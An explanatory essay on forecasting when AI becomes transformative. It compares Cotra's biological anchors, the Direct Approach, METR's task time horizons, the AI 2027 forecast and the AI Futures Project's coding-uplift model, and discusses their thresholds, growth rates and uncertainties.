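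Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in a 2020 draft report when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, then how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable.

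For the first part Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the amount of computing a brain does from birth to age 32. She adjusted it upwards because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor is the amount of computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, with the computing power of a nematode worm on average.

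Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain for each second of experience. They differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. A model learning to answer true-or-false questions might get feedback after one sentence, while a model learning to run a company might have to wait a year. Her short horizons run up to about 17 minutes of experience, the medium ones up to 12 days and the long ones up to 32 years. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but with a model that has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

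| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight | Wait from 2020, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 13 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 23 years |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 26 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 29 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 36 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 46 years |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

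The last column applies the crossing-date formula to her assumptions about growth. She assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computing required every two to three years. Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year, or one every nine months. The medium-horizon anchor is 38 doublings above GPT-3's 10²³ operations, which puts the date at about 2049.

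Her full model also limits spending to 1% of the largest economy's output and assumes that computing gets at most a million times cheaper. These limits make the dates for the high anchors much later than the table shows. The model gave an 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. When she published the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux".

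Most of the spread in these dates comes from the threshold. The lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, or 33 years even without the limits. With Cotra's weights, the standard deviation of the six medians is about three orders of magnitude, or eight years. A one-month uncertainty in the doubling time adds a standard deviation of only about three years at the medium-horizon anchor. On these figures, the threshold accounts for about 86% of the variance, not counting the considerable uncertainty within each anchor.

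Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so partly because AI had advanced faster than she expected. Two of her other reasons concerned the threshold, since she now thought a less capable system could be transformative and that training with short horizons might be enough to produce one.

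### Whether the brain's computing is a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

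He also doubted that more computing can make up for missing ideas. Cotra's assumptions about algorithms imply that a given result took only about 8 to 16 times as much computing ten years earlier. Yudkowsky's challenge, quoted in *Bio Anchors*, was to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program of 2016, but only the technology of 2006, when researchers were just beginning to publish ways of training deep neural networks. If no team could have done it, then either the threshold for that ability in 2006 was vastly higher than Cotra's assumptions imply, or there was no threshold because no amount of hardware would have worked with the known methods.

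This is a strong objection to treating any one anchor as the requirement, but a weaker one to using the anchors as limits. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and still found the report useful. His Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method shows roughly how early or late the date could be. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so a developer with enough computing power to repeat evolution's search could in principle do the same.

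The evolution anchor is a less secure upper limit than it seems. It includes the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, such as predators, weather and food. A developer would also need to know what kinds of network to search through. If the limits on price and spending hold, 10⁴¹ operations may remain unaffordable throughout this century, in which case the upper limit gives no useful date.

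A wide distribution reflects the uncertainty better than a single anchor, but its centre depends on how the forecaster combines the anchors. A comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, raises this problem. If a transformative model has to meet every requirement, the forecaster should use the highest one, and by the same logic should use the lowest if meeting any one is enough. In the simplified table, those two rules give waits of 46 and 13 years. Cotra's weighted mixture instead treats the anchors as competing guesses, one of which is roughly right.

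A reader commenting on the essay *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* described a similar difficulty with their own report. Different reasonable assumptions had given answers more than three orders of magnitude apart, so the reader explained this in the introduction and focused the report on possible pathways and how to respond to them.

### An upper bound from loss

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI proposed a threshold that doesn't depend on the brain. Their Direct Approach resembles Turing's game with a much better interrogator. Suppose a judge reads a research paper and must decide whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. If even a perfect judge can't tell, the model can write papers as well as the scientist. The compute needed to reach that point is an upper bound on the compute needed to do research that well, because a model could do excellent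 research and still be recognizable by its style.

Scaling laws connect this to compute. On average, each token of human text gives a perfect judge an amount of evidence equal to the model's excess loss, the part of the loss that further training could remove. Odds of 10 to 1 require ln 10, or about 2.3, units of evidence, so

tokens the judge needs = 2.3 / excess loss.

The Chinchilla model's excess loss was about 0.25, so a perfect judge would need only nine tokens to tell its text from human writing. A model would need an excess loss about a thousand times smaller to go undetected through a paper of 10,000 tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, that would take nearly 10²⁰ times Chinchilla's compute, or more than 10⁴³ operations, which is above even Cotra's evolution anchor.

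Human readers miss most of the evidence, as the 2025 Turing test showed, and Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for this by including a factor for how much slower people are than a perfect judge. Raising that factor tenfold, so that a reader needs ten times as many tokens, lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about three million, which is more than nine years of growth at fivefold a year. A tenfold change in the length of the paper changes the requirement by the same factor. The method also extends the scaling law across up to 20 orders of magnitude, while the tests of such laws described earlier cover three. If its assumptions hold, the method does give an upper bound, but the bound can be too high to be useful for planning.

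### What the retrospectives found

By 2026, forecasters had enough data to check much of Cotra's model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her for several assumptions that critics had attacked. Progress came largely from more computing power, and it was fairly smooth. Spending on AI and the price of computing also changed at about the rates she forecast, although she hadn't allowed for longer training runs.

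Cotra's worst error was in estimating how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on a 2020 study of six image-recognition models by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, whereas nobody can yet test an improvement on a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the forecast. Alexander uses figures from Epoch AI, which show algorithms improving threefold a year, so that the compute needed halves every seven or eight months.

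With the 3.6-fold yearly growth in compute, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months. At that pace, the simplified wait for the medium-horizon anchor falls from 29 years to 11, moving the date from 2049 to 2031. In 2025, John Crox did a fuller calculation with Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and got 2030.

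The growth rate can be a larger source of error than the threshold. The error in the growth rate moved the central date by 18 years, whereas one standard deviation in the threshold corresponds to eight years. Faster growth has also narrowed the gap between the dates implied by the lowest and highest anchors, from 33 years to about 13.

The two errors partly overlap, though, because Cotra's threshold is the compute that training would take with 2020 methods, and better algorithms lower it every year. So on a chart of raw compute, she was wrong about how fast the threshold falls. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Nobody knows which speed applies to the abilities that AI still needs to become AGI.

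Some critics had identified the weak point in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses. He mentioned the estimate of algorithmic progress, but thought the assumption about cheaper chips mattered more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that she had used single values for important rates instead of ranges. This led to an overconfident forecast, which gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

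Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete, but Alexander thinks this had not happened by 2026, because he considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count. Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably arrive before 2050, whatever the route, and forecasts have since moved closer to his view. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting models based on compute now centre on the 2030s.

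Most of the thresholds, unlike the growth rates, have not been tested against data. Alexander finds the corrected date of 2030 persuasive because it agrees with what other forecasters now expect, but they could all be wrong. Only the lowest anchor has been tested. At the measured growth rate, effective compute passed 10²⁸ in about 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%, so the result fits her model but does little to narrow the rest of the range.

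Alexander also thinks the choice of horizon matters little over so many orders of magnitude. But the short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 13 years to close at the growth rate Cotra assumed and about five at the measured rate. He rules out the short-horizon anchor because models can already do tasks that take people hours and AGI hasn't arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. In 2022 she moved her forecast to an earlier date, partly because of that possibility. The length of task a finished model can handle is a separate quantity, which researchers can measure directly.

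## Using the length of tasks as the threshold

A time horizon puts the threshold in familiar units. Most people can picture a month's work and argue about whether it takes general intelligence, which few could do for an AI trained with 10³⁴ operations. METR published its first long series of time-horizon measurements in March 2025, and many forecasters have since plotted time horizons on the vertical axis.

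### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files contains a list of commands. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Finding a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

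The researchers then timed skilled people doing the tasks. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had no measured time and used an estimate.

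Each model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR fitted the logistic curve described earlier to each model's results, relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

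Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope implies that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range from 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

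### Why one month

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to one month of work, or 167 working hours. That is 91 times o3's 110 minutes, which takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach one month at the end of 2028. Their central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above the trend line. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would be 2027 or even late 2026.

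They gave two reasons for choosing a month. One came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed classifying AGI by how long people are given to do the same task. A "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month to do the work. Ngo argued that such a system would have to be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other reason was that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as they do.

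A one-month time horizon is a much lower bar than Ngo's definition, which requires an AI to beat most experts across many kinds of work. The time horizon requires success on only half of a set of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues note this difference in a footnote, though they think an AI with this horizon might also be very capable in other fields, because AI abilities have tended to improve together.

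The comparison with new employees doesn't give a precise threshold either. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that settling into a job takes anywhere from a few weeks to over a year. Going from three weeks to a year takes four doublings, or more than two years at the original pace.

Many readers nevertheless took the study to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study was hardly about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

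### The faster trend of 2026

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

Most of the models compared were the same, so the change in doubling time came mainly from the tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change has little effect on the date for a near threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, at 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, was five doublings short of a month, so shortening the doubling time from 165 to 131 days brings the date forward by less than six months.

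By then the best models could do most of the tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates.

In a post for METR about these limits, Thomas Kwa, who led the 2025 paper, said he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. He is more confident in the slope, because the line is so long that its slope would change little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

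METR then built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, models would reach a month of work, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours, in September 2027, nearly two years before the original paper's central estimate.

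Models did worse on the tasks in the same report that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the line from 27 hours is therefore extending a trend in work that a computer can mark.

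### Why one-hour horizons did not automate one-hour work

In spring 2025 the best models had time horizons of about an hour. Most emails take much less time to write, yet people were still writing them. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave three main explanations for this.

The first is that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's later research found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In the other direction, Ho cites his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the same approach to chess. He calculated horizons of hours or days for the computers of the early 1990s, even though they could not have been relied on to do a day of office work.

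METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons. A skill with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's is almost four years behind if horizons double every seven months, and two years behind if they double every 3.6 months. The software trend shows only when AI will acquire the leading skills, but the date of AGI may depend on the skills furthest behind.

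Ho's second explanation is reliability. An assistant that gets half its emails wrong is no help, and Kwa thinks some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. METR's equation gives the horizon for any success rate p:

h_p = h₅₀ × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β),

where h₅₀ is the usual 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have a horizon of about five hours at 80%, 18 minutes at 98% and 8 minutes at 99%.

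The last two figures depend on the formula, because METR has too few tasks to test them. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers a different rule, under which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. That would put the 99% horizon at 23 minutes instead of 8. Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be nearly faultless, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

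Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% seems to delay the trend without slowing it. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon.

Ho's third explanation is that real tasks depend on context. To answer an email about a job, an AI would have to know whether Ho wanted the job and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what he and his colleague had said about it in person. METR deliberately leaves such context out of its tasks so that people and models start with the same information. It therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its engineers, so a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

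The tasks are also unusually tidy. None involves working with other people or AIs, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that because of this, and because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, given what Kwa and colleagues found when they scored their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features of real work such as scarce resources and changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. Even the messier half was tidier than most office work, though, so this is only modest evidence about real jobs.

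Better evidence has come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon estimated from these results is just over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27-hour horizon on METR's new tasks.

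In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the 80% level, where the gap is wider. He puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmark trend are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He grants that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but argues that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, so the gap is growing.

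OpenAI's figures only partly support him. The improvement between March and October corresponds to a doubling every four to five months under METR's equation with β set to 1, which is close to METR's pace. Progress at the 80% level could still be slower if models are improving on hard tasks faster than they are eliminating occasional failures on easy ones. Researchers may also hand over harder work as their tools improve, which would hide some of the progress. Seven months of data from one company are too little to establish whether the gap is constant or growing. If it is constant, the date given by the trend only needs a fixed delay added, but if it is growing, the trend's slope is also wrong.

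### If AGI has an infinite horizon

People don't seem to have a length of task beyond which they generally fail. Someone who can run a business for one year can often run it for ten, because they learn and correct mistakes along the way. If an AGI could do the same, there would be no length at which its success rate fell to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite. Growth would then have to become superexponential before AGI arrived, and extending the existing trend line would give the wrong date.

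The measurements give this only weak support. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The curve could still bend upward later, and growth did speed up in 2024, but one speed-up is different from a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the 89-day doubling time of January 2026 had shrunk by 10% with each doubling, it would have been below 60 days by November. METR instead reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks and models, but it shows no sign of continuing acceleration.

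*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after the January update, also treats the faster pace as temporary. It attributes the pace to developers rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once that share is large. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

Part of the acceleration may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet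 in early 2025, just when growth appeared to speed up. The flat difficulty in that range can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

The premise that AGI needs an infinite horizon is also questionable, because METR's human testers did not have one. Ho notes that they succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, which gives them a horizon of about an hour by the definition METR applies to models. That figure understates what people can do, because many testers gave up or guessed as a result of the way METR paid them. But even motivated experts fail at some long projects, so an AI that matched them would too.

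A forecaster could avoid the problem by asking for the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes this approach, so a system as reliable as people can have an infinite horizon without being perfect. The result depends almost entirely on how well the people did. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, Claude Opus 4.5 gets that absurd figure, more than 800,000 years, when compared with METR's testers. If well-paid people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon falls to 35.9 minutes. The projected date for matching people moves much less, from early to late 2026, but nobody would conclude from either date that AGI arrived in 2026.

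### If a finite horizon is enough

The alternative is to accept some finite horizon as good enough for AGI. The exponential can then continue, and the formula gives a date. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon taken to mark AGI | Doublings still to come | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
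| One month | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One year | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten years | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| A 40-year career | 11.5 | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

These dates are closer together than those from most other methods. At the recent pace, a forecaster who sets the threshold at month-long tasks and one who sets it at career-long tasks would give dates less than three years apart.

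The longer horizons are harder to interpret. METR's tasks are single pieces of work that can't easily be divided. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching a huge archive doesn't count as a long task, because many people could each search a part. Most human projects that last months involve several people who divide the work wherever they can, so few ten-year tasks would meet METR's definition.

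Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job entirely alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which a person and an AI exchange messages during the work. Two forecasters could therefore agree on a three-year threshold and still expect AIs with very different abilities.

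Researchers would also struggle to check that a model had crossed the threshold. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours, six times as much as all the timed work in the 2025 study. Year-long tasks would take 180,000 hours, or 90 years of one person's work. METR can estimate the lengths instead, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but the axis near the threshold would then depend partly on opinion. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

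A forecaster who uses a finite time horizon as the threshold for AGI also has to show that systems that reach it will have abilities such as lasting memory, but METR's data are almost entirely about software tasks.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast to use time horizons combined both approaches. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2026 that he again expected this "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The first big step in the scenario, in March 2027, is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

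The milestone, a superhuman coder, is narrower than AGI, which makes a threshold in hours of software work easier to defend. One of the two models behind the date started from METR's 80% horizons. Eli Lifland and his co-authors estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need, then simulated many possible paths to it. In some the horizon grew exponentially, while in others it grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The simulations also included AI tools speeding up research.

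In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which concentrated on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T₁, the wait for n doublings is

T₁ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the wait approaches 10 × T₁, when the horizon becomes infinite. The table shows this for a starting horizon of 15 minutes and an invented first doubling time of six months. It leaves out the effect of AI tools on research.

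| Horizon required | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 56 months | 38 months |
| Ten years of work | 98 months | 49 months |
| 1,000 years of work | 138 months | 55 months |
| Infinite | Never | 60 months |

The superexponential curve gives nearly the same date whichever threshold the forecaster chooses, but, as titotal pointed out, it also gives nearly the same date whatever the starting point. If today's best model had a horizon of about a thousandth of a second instead of 15 minutes, a millionfold reduction, the exponential curve would reach ten years of work ten years later than it otherwise would, and the superexponential less than ten months later. The superexponential forecast's date therefore depends very little on the measured horizon, which is supposed to be its main evidence.

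The model calculates the date from T₁, the length of the first doubling, and the 10% by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. With the same six-month first doubling, the ten-year threshold is 68 months away if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and 37 months away if each takes 15% less. Titotal objected that nobody had derived the 10% from data and that the resulting curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. He also found that a curve the project had published to illustrate its forecast did not come from the model.

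The objection about past data depends on how fast the latest doubling was. GPT-2 and o3 are 11.7 doublings and about six years apart. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before and the last took six months, all 11.7 would have taken almost eleven years, so GPT-2's level would date from 2014. To fit the actual six years, the last doubling must have taken a little over three months. That is close to the pace METR later measured for models since 2024, so the data are consistent with the 10% curve, but they are also consistent with a plain exponential that sped up once in 2024.

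Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the superexponential curve, which they had never based mainly on the fit. They argued that AGI should have an infinite horizon, and that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-day to two-day projects may require more new skills than going from one month to two, because someone who can carry out a one-month project probably already has most of the skills a two-month project requires.

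This is plausible for a programmer working alone. But longer projects can bring new demands, such as persuading colleagues or noticing that the original goal no longer makes sense. METR's tasks don't test these, so they can't show whether projects stop requiring new skills beyond some length. Even if projects do, the argument gives only the direction in which the curve bends, and the date depends on how sharply it bends.

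The AI Futures Project has since built a new model around the automation of coding, but it has the same uncertainty. Kwa reports that changing one setting, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the model's forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

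## Forecasting the automation of coding instead

Some forecasters now predict when AI will take over the programming at a company that builds AI, rather than looking for a point on the chart that stands for AGI. They expect this to happen before AGI. It involves only one kind of work, and it could bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone when the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The model's calculations use a more exact standard. Working alone in today's company with 5% of its computing power, the AI must be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI. Using today's company keeps the standard fixed as engineers hand over routine work and take on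 other tasks. A company is unlikely to test this by removing its engineers, but the milestone leaves much less room for dispute than AGI does.

### From a time horizon to effective compute

The simplest forecast would extend METR's trend to the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The group wanted to allow for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development, so its December 2025 model works with effective compute instead:

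1. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, initially chose three years.
2. They estimate how much effective compute has to grow for the horizon to double, and whether later doublings take more growth or less.
3. Adding up the growth for every doubling between today's horizon and the chosen one gives the effective compute required.
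4. The model simulates the growth of effective compute from chips, research staff and AI help, and the date is when it reaches the requirement.

The second step matters most. Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes g times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. The AI 2027 forecast's superexponential curve is similar, but in terms of time, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Going from 22 minutes to three years of work takes 14 doublings. If g is 0.9, all 14 together need 7.7 times as many orders of magnitude as the first alone. If g is 1, they need 14 times as many, and if g is 1.1, they need 28 times as many.

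In the model, g is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Kwa found that changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, a plain exponential (g = 1) delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the milestone came in 2030.

The horizon chosen in the first step is also a judgement. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter horizon and faster measured growth helped move his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

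### Two more measures

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The group kept the time horizon but added company revenue and coding uplift as other ways to set the requirement.

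Revenue is easy to measure, and it had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extends that relationship and guesses the leading AI company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers. The group expects annual revenue growth to slow from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

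Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo wanted to use it in December 2025, but nobody had measured it regularly. By August the group preferred it to other measures, because they thought they had a better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of what its time horizon or its developer's revenue would be.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast. The group's simple model therefore tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assumes that it grows exponentially. With u₀ for the present uplift, u* for the threshold and D for the doubling time,

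wait = D × log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The part that AI adds then has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The group's full model implies a threshold of 32, which would add less than four months.

The present uplift has a much larger effect.

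| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Months until it reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | 48 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 | 25 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | 17 |

The first two rows differ by 0.16 in uplift, but their dates are almost a year apart because the gain from AI is five times as large in the second. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thinks its own figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even without METR's figures, the range is wide. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which gives a wait of 24 months, while the Anthropic survey gives 13 months.

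Changing the measure has therefore moved much of the uncertainty from the threshold to the present value. This is an improvement because researchers can measure the present value now, by timing engineers with and without AI, but can't measure an Automated Coder until one exists.

The doubling time is uncertain. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model used in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. The surveys also used different measures, since the earlier figure is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that the bias would have had to grow a lot to explain the increase. He settled on five months partly out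 of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would shorten the wait from 21 months to 15.

The threshold of 20 also depends on assumptions about how people and AI divide the work. By definition, an Automated Coder working alone matches the human coders working alone. If their work were fully interchangeable, combining them would only double the output, and the threshold would be 2. The threshold is higher because, in the model, the AI is very fast at most tasks but slow at a few hard ones, which people can take over.

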